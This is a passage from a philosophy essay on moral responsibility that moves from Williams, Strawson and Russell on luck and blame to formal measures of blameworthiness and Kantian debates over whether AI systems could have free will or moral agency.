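Williams takes up the same idea in a passage on Oedipus, which Chopra quotes in *Sam Harris Should Read Bernard Williams*. The passage concerns an aspect of responsibility that we see when we don't begin with the public's response. Sophocles' whole play leads up to the discovery that Oedipus did it. Williams thinks we can understand his horror without believing in pollution, because we know that what we have done has an authority in our lives, whether or not we meant to do it. In the morality system, by contrast, the fact that I did something has no special significance, and the only question is whether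 I voluntarily did wrong.

"Graded control" therefore describes Williams's argument of 1962 well, but not his later work, where control is only one element of responsibility. He says there that every conception of responsibility takes some account of what is voluntary, but that "no conception of responsibility confines response entirely to the voluntary". The lorry driver could not control whether the child ran out, yet he would be wrong to think that the death had no more to do with him than with a passer-by. The two positions are compatible if we take the earlier one to be about blame and the later one to be about everything people may owe for what they do.

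Someone who thinks that responsibility requires control can use this distinction against Williams. Nobody is entitled to punish or resent the driver, so he isn't accountable for the death in the sense that matters for moral agency. What he owes the parents may be closer to kindness than to a debt. This seems right about the driver, so his case doesn't show that people can deserve blame for what they couldn't control. But luck also affects blame. If two people drive home equally drunk and equally reckless, and one of them kills a pedestrian, we usually blame her more. And if she drinks because of a temperament she was born with, luck contributed to her recklessness too.

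### Is it fair?

Many people think it is unfair to blame someone for something beyond their control. Thomas Nagel, who replied to Williams in 1976, thought we commonly accept this principle but keep making judgements that violate it. A defender of the principle would say that we should blame the two drunk drivers equally and admit that our stronger feelings about one of them are a reaction to the death.

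Williams can accept some of this. We might agree that the two drivers were equally reckless and still think that the one who killed a pedestrian must answer for the death and owes the family something that the other driver doesn't. But if we also apply the principle to the causes of a person's character, we will have to excuse the arsonist too, since he didn't choose everything that made him greedy. On these terms, nobody could be responsible without having created her own character from nothing. Williams replies that we should want blame to be fairer, and that the superficial idea of the voluntary helps, but that we can't make blame ultimately fair.

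This is a good reply to the demand for total control, but a weaker one to someone who wants us to blame people only for what they could reasonably have avoided. In the ordinary sense of "could", the arsonist could have kept his matches in his pocket, and the lorry driver couldn't have stopped in time. This modest principle seems compatible with most of what Williams says, provided it applies to blame and not to regret or compensation.

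Paul Russell, whose doctoral work Williams supervised, argues in *Recasting Responsibility* that both Williams and the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) reject the condition of control, and that Hume sometimes goes further. Hume thinks holding someone responsible means feeling approval or disapproval of her lasting qualities of mind. People reveal these qualities in gestures and feelings as well as in deliberate acts, and mostly haven't chosen them. On Russell's reading, Hume sees nothing unfair in judging people for such qualities, as long as we see the person accurately and respond calmly and with moderation. Hume even extends this view to wit and memory. He distinguishes these from moral virtues mainly because praise, blame and punishment can change how honest people are but can't make them more or less clever.

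Hume's view is hard to accept in full. We may think less of a man for being dull, but we don't usually hold him responsible for it. Russell himself calls the claim about natural abilities controversial, and says we can reject it and still accept that people are responsible for moral qualities they didn't choose.

Hume and Williams also differ over people who are unmoved by blame. Williams thinks that when we blame someone for a particular act, we treat him as if he had a reason to act better, even if nothing he cared about at the time gave him one. Because most people want the respect of those they respect, the blame may give him the reason he lacked. Queloz adds that blame has this effect only if we aren't using it merely as a tool. A man who thinks you are blaming him just to improve his behaviour will probably resent it. Williams says that we stop blaming people who don't care what anyone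 thinks of them, and regard them as hopeless or dangerous.

Russell thinks this is a mistake, and that Williams has kept too much of the morality system. He gives the example of Robert Harris, a murderer whom California executed in 1992. Gary Watson wrote that Harris had the moral understanding that a child might lack, but that "his heart is frozen". If people who can't be reached were exempt from blame, the most callous would escape it because of their callousness. Russell points out that blame isn't the same as punishment. We can blame someone silently, or after he has died, when there is no chance of improving him.

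Russell seems to have the better argument here. We may see no use in telling a man like Harris what we think of him, but it doesn't follow that we would be wrong to think it. The dispute also affects who counts as a moral agent. In Russell's amended version of Hume's view, a moral agent must understand other people's moral reactions and the reasons behind them, but need not be able to share those reasons. Williams requires more, because he thinks blame must have some prospect of moving the person we blame.

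### Is there any standard?

If there is no correct way to combine the four elements, it may seem that we can't criticise a society for combining them badly. Suppose a village banishes a woman because her cow wandered into the road and caused a fatal accident. The villagers could say that they give more weight to cause than we do. Williams faces a similar question about his attack on the morality system. Watanabe (2024) notes in *Morality as Misconception of Life* that anyone who criticises morality has to explain which morality she is criticising and on what grounds.

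One ground is that a practice rests on a false belief. If the villagers banish the woman because they think her presence will poison the wells, we can tell them it won't. Williams says that without the belief in pollution, the fixed penalty in the Athenian speeches would be unjust and unintelligible. His main complaint against the morality system is also that it depends on something false.

We can also ask what a practice is for and whether it serves that purpose. Williams says that to judge a legal system, we have to work back to what we want from the law and how much power we think society should have over individuals. The four elements also rule out some practices. Corrupt judges who convict a man they know to be innocent have to pretend that he did it, rather than announce that they have adopted a different conception of responsibility.

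These grounds are enough to condemn many bad practices, but not all. If the villagers have no false beliefs and banish the woman because they care more about keeping cattle off the road than about whether people can foresee their punishments, Williams can only appeal to values they may not share, such as a person's control over her own life. This probably would not have troubled him, since he doubted that ethical criticism could rest on anything firmer. Kantians will see it as a serious weakness, because they believe the woman has a claim on her neighbours whatever the neighbours care about.

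### Williams and Strawson

P. F. Strawson was less interested than Williams in criticising our practices. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), he argued that holding people responsible means being prone to feelings such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which express a demand that people show one another goodwill. We don't make this demand of young children, and we excuse people who did harm without ill will. Even if earlier causes determine everything we do, it doesn't follow that everybody has an excuse or is like a young child. Strawson therefore thought that we could do without what he called the "panicky metaphysics" of uncaused choices. He also thought that although we can criticise particular feelings, the whole framework of these feelings neither needs nor allows a justification from outside.

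In *Responsibility After 'Morality'*, Russell (2024) argues that Williams agreed with much of this. Neither of them thought that responsibility requires freedom from causes, or that blame is merely a way to improve behaviour. Russell also denies that Williams was a sceptic about responsibility in general. Williams rejected only the morality system's version, which he considered local to the modern West.

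But Strawson meant to describe our ordinary practice, and on the whole he was content with it. Williams thought that the morality system had distorted our practice and that we needed to "recast our ethical conceptions". Strawson also said little about luck and was fairly cheerful about how much our past has shaped us. Williams thought that if we are honest with ourselves, we will find it disturbing that we are responsible for lives that depend so much on chance. Russell calls this a form of pessimism and stresses that it comes from accepting responsibility rather than doubting it.

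Russell thinks Strawson's essay leaves it unclear whether he was defending the morality system's idea of responsibility or only the broader claim that every human society needs some feelings of this kind. R. Jay Wallace, who developed Strawson's theory, combined it with a Kantian account of rational self-control. Russell argues that if Strawson meant to defend the morality system, he failed, because he never dealt with the worries about luck. The broader claim is more plausible and is compatible with Williams's criticisms.

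Russell concludes that philosophers divide this debate over the wrong question. They usually ask whether people can be responsible if earlier causes determine what they do. Williams thought it matters more whether we expect responsibility to be free of luck, and that many philosophers on both sides of the usual debate do expect this. He said much less about how people would treat one another once they gave up that expectation. Strawson and Williams would presumably both blame the arsonist, excuse the sleepwalker and try to comfort the lorry driver.

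## How control and intention can be defined by degrees

Williams held in 1962 that people have different degrees of rational control over what they do, but he didn't say how to measure that control. We may agree that the spiteful adult who turned off the heating had more control than the ten-year-old in a temper without knowing what control consists of. Philosophers have since analysed control as sensitivity to reasons, and computer scientists have written formulas for causal responsibility, blame and intention.

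### Responding to reasons

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the control that responsibility requires. In their finished account, a person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces it is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. They define a mechanism as whatever process actually produces the action, such as ordinary practical reasoning.

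Someone can have guidance control without being able to do anything else. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) contrasts it with regulative control, which is real access to alternatives. He thinks responsibility needs only guidance control, so people could be responsible even if earlier causes determined everything they did. We still have to ask how the mechanism behind an action would work in other situations, but only to learn what it is like, much as we learn that a glass is fragile by asking what would happen if somebody dropped it.

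Receptivity, one of the two parts of responsiveness, is the ability to recognise reasons. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) gives the example of someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket. If the ticket had cost $5 million, she would presumably have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But her receptivity would make no sense if she would not have recognised $6 million as too much. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require a person to recognise reasons in an understandable pattern. They also require some of these reasons to be moral.

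Reactivity is the ability to turn reasons into choices and actions, and here they require much less. There only needs to be one possible situation in which the same mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art* describes Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she wouldn't stop even to help her injured mother, although she knows she should. On this view, if she would stop for $1,000 or more, she can act on reasons, so we can blame her for ignoring her mother. This assumes that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other. Many critics reject that assumption, because being able to stop dancing for money doesn't obviously show that she could stop for her mother.

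The mechanism must also be the person's own. Fischer says that people make their mechanisms their own by taking responsibility for them as they grow up. A child comes to believe that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly resent or praise her for them. She must acquire these beliefs in an appropriate way, so ownership depends partly on her history. One worry is that a man who never came to see himself as answerable to anyone would escape responsibility, even though that refusal may be what we blame him for.

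### More and less responsive

Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold, although they accept that people above it can deserve more or less blame. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) argue that responsibility itself comes in degrees, because both receptivity and reactivity to reasons do.

Coates and Swenson imagine two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia is depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a favourite film. Both knew they ought to come, and both would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars, so both pass the test for reactivity. But Thomas would also have come if the film had been a little duller, while Marcia would have needed a reason more like the fire. Coates and Swenson propose that a person is more reactive if a smaller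 change in her situation would have led her to act on a sufficient reason. This is also what they mean when they say it was harder for Marcia to keep her promise.

Receptivity to reasons can vary in how many kinds of reason a person recognises and in how understandable the pattern of recognition is. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a shop. Both would have walked away if they had noticed a security camera, so they seem about equally reactive to reasons. But Alexandra has had less time to learn what moral reasons there are and how much they matter, and Coates and Swenson think this makes her less responsible. Ownership could presumably vary too. A teenager might accept that others can fairly resent her for hitting them, but not yet for spreading gossip.

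This account explains well what the adult who turned off the heating has more of than the child, but it lets us only rank degrees of control, not measure them. Coates and Swenson say that we can't work out how similar two situations are by counting the differences between them, so we can say that Marcia had less control than Thomas but not that she had half as much. We also need to know when a mechanism is still the same one. If Marcia leaps up because the building is on fire, she may still be acting on her depressed reasoning, or fear may have replaced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Fischer and Ravizza have no principled way to tell.

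The ranking can also go wrong. A fanatic who has devoted his life to a cruel cause may be further from changing his mind than a half-hearted follower, but we don't usually blame him less for that. Coates and Swenson consider a similar objection about racists, who may not recognize the reasons to treat everyone equally, and reply that a person's present receptivity isn't the only thing that affects how responsible she is. That seems correct, but it means we can't infer someone's responsibility from her present control alone.

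Todd and Tognazzini raise a different problem with an example in which Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He understands that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't see that yours is. He recognises nearly all the reasons other people do and can act on them, so he appears to have guidance control. Yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't see. If Fischer and Ravizza reply that Tony's pattern of recognising reasons isn't understandable, they must also excuse him for slapping Jessica, although he knew that it would hurt her and that her pain was a reason not to do it.

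One remedy is to require that a person be able to recognise the reason that actually applied. On this view, no single overall amount of control settles what a person is responsible for, because she might be very responsive to reasons in general but not at all responsive to the one that applied.

### Shares in an outcome

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern begin with the idea that one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This idea gives an odd result when a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. If any one voter had changed her mind, the candidate would still have won 10–1, so the idea implies that none of the votes was a cause of the victory.

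They therefore count a vote as a cause if the result would have depended on it after some changes to the other votes. The fewer the changes, the greater the degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on this vote. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, when one more switch would change the outcome. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six majority voters, and their degree is 1. The five on the losing side have degree 0. In a 1,001–0 election, each voter's degree is only 1/501.

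These degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. Each of the six majority voters in the 6–5 election has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure qualitatively captures how people allocate responsibility. But it doesn't fit every case. The only voter in a 1–0 election and a majority voter in a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second might reasonably say that others voted the same way. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and say that both are needed to answer moral questions.

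Legal liability sometimes doesn't depend on degrees of responsibility. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the outcome would depend on either person's throw if the other hadn't thrown. But under American tort law, if Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

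### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility depends on the facts, whether or not anybody knew them. The degree of blame, as Chockler and Halpern define it, depends on what the agent believed before acting. They take each situation she considered possible, multiply her degree of responsibility in that situation by the probability she gave it, and add up the results.

Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle has the bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But each of them thought there was one chance in ten that he had the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10.

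Someone can therefore be fully responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it. A child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity may have a degree of responsibility of 1 for her father's death and a degree of blame of 0, because she had no idea that it could kill him. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure also has a degree of blame of 0, if we calculate it from what he believed. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that we should use what the doctor ought to have believed, in which case the doctor's degree of blame is high. Chockler and Halpern allow for either choice. But deciding what the doctor ought to have known requires a judgement about his duties, which the formula doesn't provide.

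### Alternatives, cost and intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add two things that the earlier measure left out, the agent's alternatives and her preferences. To find out how blameworthy an action a is for a bad outcome φ, they compare it with an alternative action a′. They first ask how much more likely a made the outcome:

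δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

db_N(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the cost of an action to the agent, and N is a number larger than any cost. The larger N is, the less cost counts as an excuse. Her degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value we get from comparing her action with each alternative.

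In one example, a man stands beside a lever. If he does nothing, six people will die. If he pulls it, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of 0.2. He does nothing. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and if pulling the lever would have been no greater burden to him than doing nothing, his degree of blameworthiness is also 0.8. For each of the other five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so his degree of blameworthiness is 0, because he couldn't have prevented them.

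If the lever would have burnt his hand, at a cost of 4 units, his blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × (10 − 4)/10 = 0.48 when N is 10, but only to 0.768 when N is 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the choice of N is somewhat subjective, so two people who agree on all the facts could reach different figures. They also don't always use the agent's own probabilities. A drunk driver may sincerely believe that he is unlikely to hit anyone, but we wouldn't want to blame him less for being overconfident.

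Under their definition, an agent intended an effect of her action, roughly, if she would have had no reason to prefer that action had the effect been guaranteed without it. In their example, a man values earning $1,000 at 5 units, impressing his girlfriend at 3, pleasing his parents at 2 and working at −1. He takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 5 + 3 − 1 = 7.

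Compared with staying at home, he intended both to earn the money and to impress his girlfriend. Staying at home would have been worth only 5 if he could have had the money anyway, and only 3 if he could have had her admiration anyway. He would have stayed at home only if he could have had both, which would have been worth 8. But suppose everyone had expected him to take a different job that paid the same and would have pleased his parents but not impressed his girlfriend. That job is worth 5 + 2 − 1 = 6. If he could have had her admiration anyway, it would have been worth 9 and he would have taken it. Compared with the expected job, then, he intended only to impress her.

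This matches how we talk, because we tend not to mention aims that anyone in his position would have achieved. It also makes intention depend on which alternatives we consider. Williams and Queloz disagreed about whether a cashier who hands over money at gunpoint acts voluntarily. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would say that she intended to hand it over if we count getting shot as an option, but not if we think she had no real choice.

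On this definition, people either intend an effect or don't. We could make intention a matter of degree by asking how much each effect contributed to the decision. When we compare the job with not working, for instance, the money contributed 5 units and the girlfriend 3.

### The murderer with a backup

These measures can produce different results for the same person. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a case in which Jones poisons Smith's drink for his own reasons, and Smith dies. Unknown to Jones, Black also wants Smith dead. If Jones had not poisoned the drink, Black would have given him a loaded gun and persuaded him to shoot Smith.

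Jones seems to have had guidance control, since he acted on his own reasoning and Black never interfered. But if Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones chose, so δ is 1 − 1 = 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death would then be 0, although he caused and intended it. They find this reasonable, and add that in real life nobody can be certain that such a plan will work. If Black had only a 30% chance of success, Jones's degree of blameworthiness would be 0.7.

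Coates and Swenson take the opposite view, that two people who commit murder from the same motives are equally to blame, even if somebody was waiting to make sure one of them went through with it. This seems right, because Black did nothing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could reply that Jones is still fully blameworthy for poisoning the drink, which he could have avoided. But most people would also blame him for the death. The formula seems to measure how much difference his choice made to the outcome, which is often a good guide to how much we should blame someone, but isn't the same thing.

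### Whether a machine could make choices

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents always have choices. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) goes further. It lists control, causation and belief as conditions of responsibility, but assumes that the agent meets the control condition. That assumption is reasonable for an adult deciding whether to pull a lever, but for a machine it presupposes an answer to the main question, which is whether the machine has control. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes the related point that a system able to represent complex moral judgements may still lack control over the things those judgements are about.

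The philosopher Christian List tries to say what such control would be. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

- It is an intentional agent, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It sometimes has alternative possibilities, meaning different courses of action that it could take.
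- It has causal control over its actions, because its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List borrows his method from Daniel Dennett, who thought we should treat something as an agent if doing so explains its behaviour well. We explain people's votes by their preferences and the parties on offer, and we would learn very little by tracking each of their neurons. Such explanations presuppose alternatives, since nobody can choose between parties if she could vote for only one.

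List tests for causal control with two questions. When he raises his arm to vote in a committee, would he have kept it down if he hadn't intended to vote yes? And would he still have raised it in slightly different circumstances, given the same intention? If the answer to both is yes, his intention made the difference, even though it depends on physical states of his brain. We could apply the same test to the AI agent that switched off the heating. Its goal of reducing the bill controlled the command if the agent would not have sent the command without that goal, and would have sent it in similar conditions with the goal.

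List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it, so a computer can have alternatives even when the exact state of its hardware fixes what it does next. Suppose the heating agent has the goal of cutting the bill and represents the flat as empty. Many exact states of its chips would fit this description. Some might lead it to switch off the heating, and others to ask the owner first. Both actions are therefore possible given only the agent's goals and beliefs, even though its exact state allows only one. List thinks possibility at the level of goals and beliefs is what matters for free will, in people as well as machines.

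A sceptic could object that the alternatives List describes only reflect our ignorance. A roulette wheel also has many possible results if we leave out enough detail, even if physics fixes where the ball will land. List can reply that nobody explains the wheel's behaviour by its goals, so its possible results aren't choices. Kant would still say that the machine has only the freedom of a turnspit. But List's argument at least shows that if deterministic hardware ruled out free will in a machine, deterministic brains would rule it out in us. Anyone who thinks that people could be free in a deterministic world therefore needs another reason to deny that machines could be.

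List's conditions would be too easy to meet if every goal-like description counted. We can say that a chess computer prefers some positions to others, or that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. List therefore says that we shouldn't attribute free will to a system unless treating it as an agent explains it better than the alternatives do. Treating a thermostat as a simple mechanism explains it just as well. That may not be true of a very complex AI system, just as it isn't true of people.

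This makes it sound as if a system could lose its free will when engineers found a simpler explanation of how it works. List can avoid this result by treating good explanations as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. He compares them to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. On that reading, a system might not be an agent even if we can explain it only as one.

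List thinks a machine that met all three conditions would also need the capacity for moral thought to be a moral agent. He thinks many animals may have free will in his sense but can't bear moral responsibility because they lack that capacity.

### A lower bar, and the thermostat

In 2004, Floridi and Sanders proposed a much less demanding standard. They required only that an agent be interactive (it and its surroundings affect each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an immediate outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it responds). They called such an agent a moral agent if it can do moral good or harm. They held that a moral agent need not have "free will, mental states or responsibility" (quoted in List).

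Some household devices meet this standard. A thermostat that learns when a family is at home responds to the temperature, follows its own timer and revises its schedule, and it could cause harm by letting pipes freeze. One practical reason for such a broad category is that we may need to monitor, correct or disconnect harmful systems whether or not anyone could blame them. But Floridi and Sanders separate moral agency from responsibility, so a system may meet their standard without giving anyone grounds to hold it responsible. List thinks they set free will aside partly because they assumed it required special inner states found only in humans or superhuman beings.

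A simple faulty thermostat is a useful test of the other measures. If it alone switched off the heating, and the pipes would not have burst otherwise, its degree of responsibility for the flood is 1, six times that of each voter in the 11–0 election. This result wouldn't trouble Chockler and Halpern, who apply their measure to machine parts themselves. An engineer who finds that a component has a degree of 1 for some outcome can conclude that she needs a backup without concluding that the component did anything wrong.

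The formula for blameworthiness can also give the thermostat a high figure. Suppose the pipes had a 90% chance of bursting with the heating off and a 10% chance with it on, and that neither setting had any cost to the thermostat. Then δ is 0.8, the same as for the man at the lever. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intend their definition for agents with beliefs and preferences, so they could say that we have misused it. But then we have to decide whether something is such an agent before we calculate how blameworthy it is, so we can't use the calculation to decide.

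Measuring control more precisely would not help either. A thermostat that keeps a room within half a degree of its target controls the temperature better than a person could by hand. Fischer and Ravizza can still explain why it isn't a moral agent, because they require a mechanism that is receptive to moral reasons, and the thermostat would switch off the heating whether the flat was empty or had a baby asleep in it.

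## Whether a machine could have rational capacity in Kant's sense

Fischer and Ravizza exclude the thermostat because it doesn't respond to moral reasons, whereas a Kantian would exclude it because it has no will. Kant never discussed artificial intelligence, but several philosophers have used his theory to argue that no machine could have a will, however well it reasoned. Their arguments concern freedom, autonomy, self-consciousness and the ability to do wrong.

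### Freedom and physical law

The shortest argument comes from Dieter Schönecker, in *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a collection he edited with Hyeongjoo Kim. It has three steps:

1. Moral obligation presupposes transcendental freedom, the power to act without earlier causes determining the action.
2. The laws of physics determine what a computer does, so no computer is free in this sense.
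3. Practical reason, which is the power to know and will the good, requires this freedom, so no computer has practical reason.

Schönecker finds this so obvious that he spends most of his chapter on a different argument, that machines lack moral feelings.

Adding randomness to the computer wouldn't give it transcendental freedom. Language models usually involve chance already, because the network gives each possible next word a probability and the software then draws one according to those probabilities. But transcendental freedom is more than the absence of a determining cause. Schönecker points out that it is also the power to determine oneself, which, unlike chance, is not lawless. Without relying on Kant, Keshet (2026) similarly argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a model doesn't become the author of its output just because a random draw could have produced a different one.

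But on Kant's view, the second step is just as true of everything we can observe people do, so if it ruled out freedom, nobody would be free. Schönecker knows this, and explains in a note that for Kant an agent can be free in one respect and determined in another. The same might then be true of a computer, since physics describes the computer as it appears to us, and Kant says we can't know what anything is in itself. To reach his conclusion, Schönecker needs the stronger premise that nothing free underlies the computer's behaviour, which physics can't establish.

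He could answer that we have a special reason to think people are free, because each of us is conscious of the moral law. This is a fair answer, but it no longer relies on the laws of physics. It also works only in the first person, because a person is conscious only of her own duty. If she assumes that her neighbour is free too, she presumably does so because he resembles her. A computer resembles her much less, but she has to judge how much resemblance is enough, and can't deduce it.

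Another reply draws on Frankfurt's case of Jones, who poisons Smith while Black waits to intervene. In the same collection, Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker observe that if Jones is responsible although he couldn't have avoided killing Smith, robots might be responsible even if they aren't free. This argument is unlikely to persuade a Kantian. Black's plan takes away Jones's alternatives, but Kant's question is whether Jones is the source of his own decision, and we have no reason to doubt that he is.

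### A self-governing will

A Kantian can leave hidden causes aside and ask whether a machine could govern itself. Manna and Nath (2021) argue in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that it couldn't, because programmers choose its commands to please its users. Its will would then be heteronomous, Kant's word for a will that takes its law from something outside itself.

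Benossi and Bernecker give a fuller version of the argument, starting from Kant's definition of a will as the power to act on one's idea of a law. Robots behave according to rules, but Benossi and Bernecker find it implausible that robots act on any idea of those rules. They think robots follow rules blindly, whether engineers wrote them or the robots learned them.

Benossi and Bernecker add that a moral agent must be autonomous, which Kant's readers understand in two ways. On the more demanding reading, a rational being gives itself the moral law. Benossi and Bernecker say no robot could do this, because any law it had would come from what Kant calls "an alien hand". They rely on a less demanding reading from the Kant scholars Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek, on which we make the moral law binding on ourselves, though we don't create it. A woman who learned from her parents that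 she should keep her promises is still autonomous if she now accepts the authority of that principle. Benossi and Bernecker conclude that robots can't be autonomous even in this sense, because robots seem unable to make the moral law valid for themselves.

On the second reading, getting its principles from someone else can't stop a robot from being autonomous, because then no well-brought-up child would be autonomous either. So the argument depends on the claim that a robot couldn't accept a principle's authority. Benossi and Bernecker do little to support this claim. They say only that robots "seem" unable to do this, then conclude that it is impossible.

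A machine that can state a principle, apply it to a new case and notice that an instruction conflicts with it is also less clearly following rules blindly. The rules its chips use to multiply numbers are different from any principles it might act on, just as the chemistry of nerve cells is different from the principle on which someone returns a borrowed book. But a Kantian can reasonably say that applying a law is different from being bound by it. A lawyer in Norway can work out what Brazilian tax law requires without thinking that she owes Brazil anything. A machine might apply the moral law in the same way, without taking itself to be bound by it, and we couldn't tell from its answers to moral questions whether it did.

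### One "I"

Kant holds that "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's thoughts. If you see something red, feel something smooth and hear a crunch, you can experience a single apple only because all three perceptions belong to the same subject. Jo argues in *Can AI Will?* that acting requires a similar unity, which we express by saying "I will". People have conflicting desires. A person unites hers by deciding, on some principle, which to act on, and she regards both the desires and the decision as her own.

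Jo takes from Kant's *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* the idea that an incentive can move a free will only if the person has made it part of her maxim. Suppose a hungry man on a train is sitting beside a sleeping stranger who has a sandwich. His hunger doesn't force him to take it. If he does, he has accepted his hunger as a good enough reason to steal, and that is why we can blame him. Jo concludes that a machine, however intelligent, can't be a moral agent until it forms desires of its own and ascribes them to itself from a first-person perspective.

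Keshet defends a similar condition, that responsible agents must attribute their actions to themselves and own them as commitments. Someone who says "I'll be there at six" has made a commitment, and we can complain if she doesn't come. In Keshet's view, a language model that produces the same sentence makes no commitment, because a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes how it works. But a complete cell-by-cell description of a brain wouldn't include commitments either, so Keshet also needs his claim that the model's words have meaning only for the people who use them.

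The best reply to the argument from self-consciousness draws on Kant's own denial that we can infer a soul from "I think" or know what kind of thing does the thinking. The philosopher Andrew Brook therefore interpreted him in 1994 as a functionalist, someone who defines mental states by what they do and not by what they are made of. If Brook is right, anything with the right organisation could have the unity that Jo describes. In Kim and Schönecker's collection, Tobias Schlicht reports Henry Allison's objection that Brook's picture of the mind as an information processor leaves out its self-conscious character. Schlicht adds that Kant also thought of the understanding as spontaneous, which seems incompatible with materialism.

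These may well be good objections to Brook's reading of Kant. But spontaneity is characteristic of freedom, so a Kantian who relies on it returns to the argument from freedom. If she relies only on the unity of an agent's desires and decisions, it is hard to see why a machine could not have that unity.

This unity is easier to doubt in present systems, because it is unclear what "I" would refer to. Many copies of a language model can run at once, and one may be deleting a file that another needs. A system that kept track of its aims for months and treated its earlier mistakes as its own would come closer to meeting Jo's condition than one that started over with every conversation.

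### The ability to do wrong

For Kant, a holy will such as God's has no duties, because the moral law is a duty only for someone who can break it. If we can hold a being accountable only when it has duties, then a machine that could never do wrong wouldn't be a moral agent. In *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) argue similarly that AI has no will, because it never has to choose between its inclinations and the moral law.

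The philosopher Thomas Powers thinks a lack of inclinations would make a machine a better Kantian, because it would never suffer from weakness of will and would have nothing to regret. Powers is right that a rational will doesn't need temptations. Kant describes the holy will as one whose maxims necessarily agree with the laws of autonomy. But by the usual definition, a being that can't act wrongly isn't a moral agent.

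A reliable machine needn't have anything like a holy will. God does no wrong because he is perfectly rational, whereas a machine might do no wrong only because a filter blocks some of its commands. Machines can also have conflicting aims. Benossi and Bernecker point out that a driverless car might have to choose between protecting people and keeping its passengers comfortable. They think that if robots could be moral agents at all, they would be more like humans than like angels. It isn't obvious, though, that a car could be tempted by the aim of giving a smooth ride.

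*What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics?* argues that if a genuine moral agent must be able to act immorally, we can't morally want to build one, and should want only machines that simulate moral behaviour. But if a simulation is good enough for robots, it is hard to say why we should want anything else for people. The paper presents this as a reason to reject Kant's ethics, which it argues assumes the religious doctrine that humans are fallen. A Kantian would presumably reply that we value people as ends in themselves, not only for their good behaviour.

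### Tonkens's challenge

In 2009, Ryan Tonkens used the same premise to argue that Kantian ethics forbids building Kantian machines. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents Tonkens's argument as a dilemma. If engineers fail to make a machine autonomous in Kant's sense, they have made a tool that needs human direction. Tonkens's example is a military robot that couldn't hold its fire when given a sound order to shoot. If the engineers succeed, they have created a being with dignity in order to use it, and so have treated it merely as a means. They would also owe it rights and opportunities like a human being's, which Tonkens assumes they don't want to grant.

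White accepts much of this, including the claim that a Kantian machine must be able to act immorally. But he argues that Kantian ethics requires us to create fully autonomous machines, rather than forbidding it. He compares engineers to parents, who are responsible for how they raise their children.

We can answer Tonkens without going as far as White. Kant forbids using someone *merely* as a means. A couple who have a child partly because they want help on the farm do not wrong her if they also care for her and let her choose another life. An engineer could meet the same standard by letting the machine refuse its work. Few companies would want to sell such a machine, so Tonkens may be right about most of the reasons people have for building one. But his argument is about whether we may create a machine with moral agency, not whether we can. Bad reasons for creating the machine would not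 stop it from being a moral agent, just as a child is still a person if her parents had her for selfish reasons.

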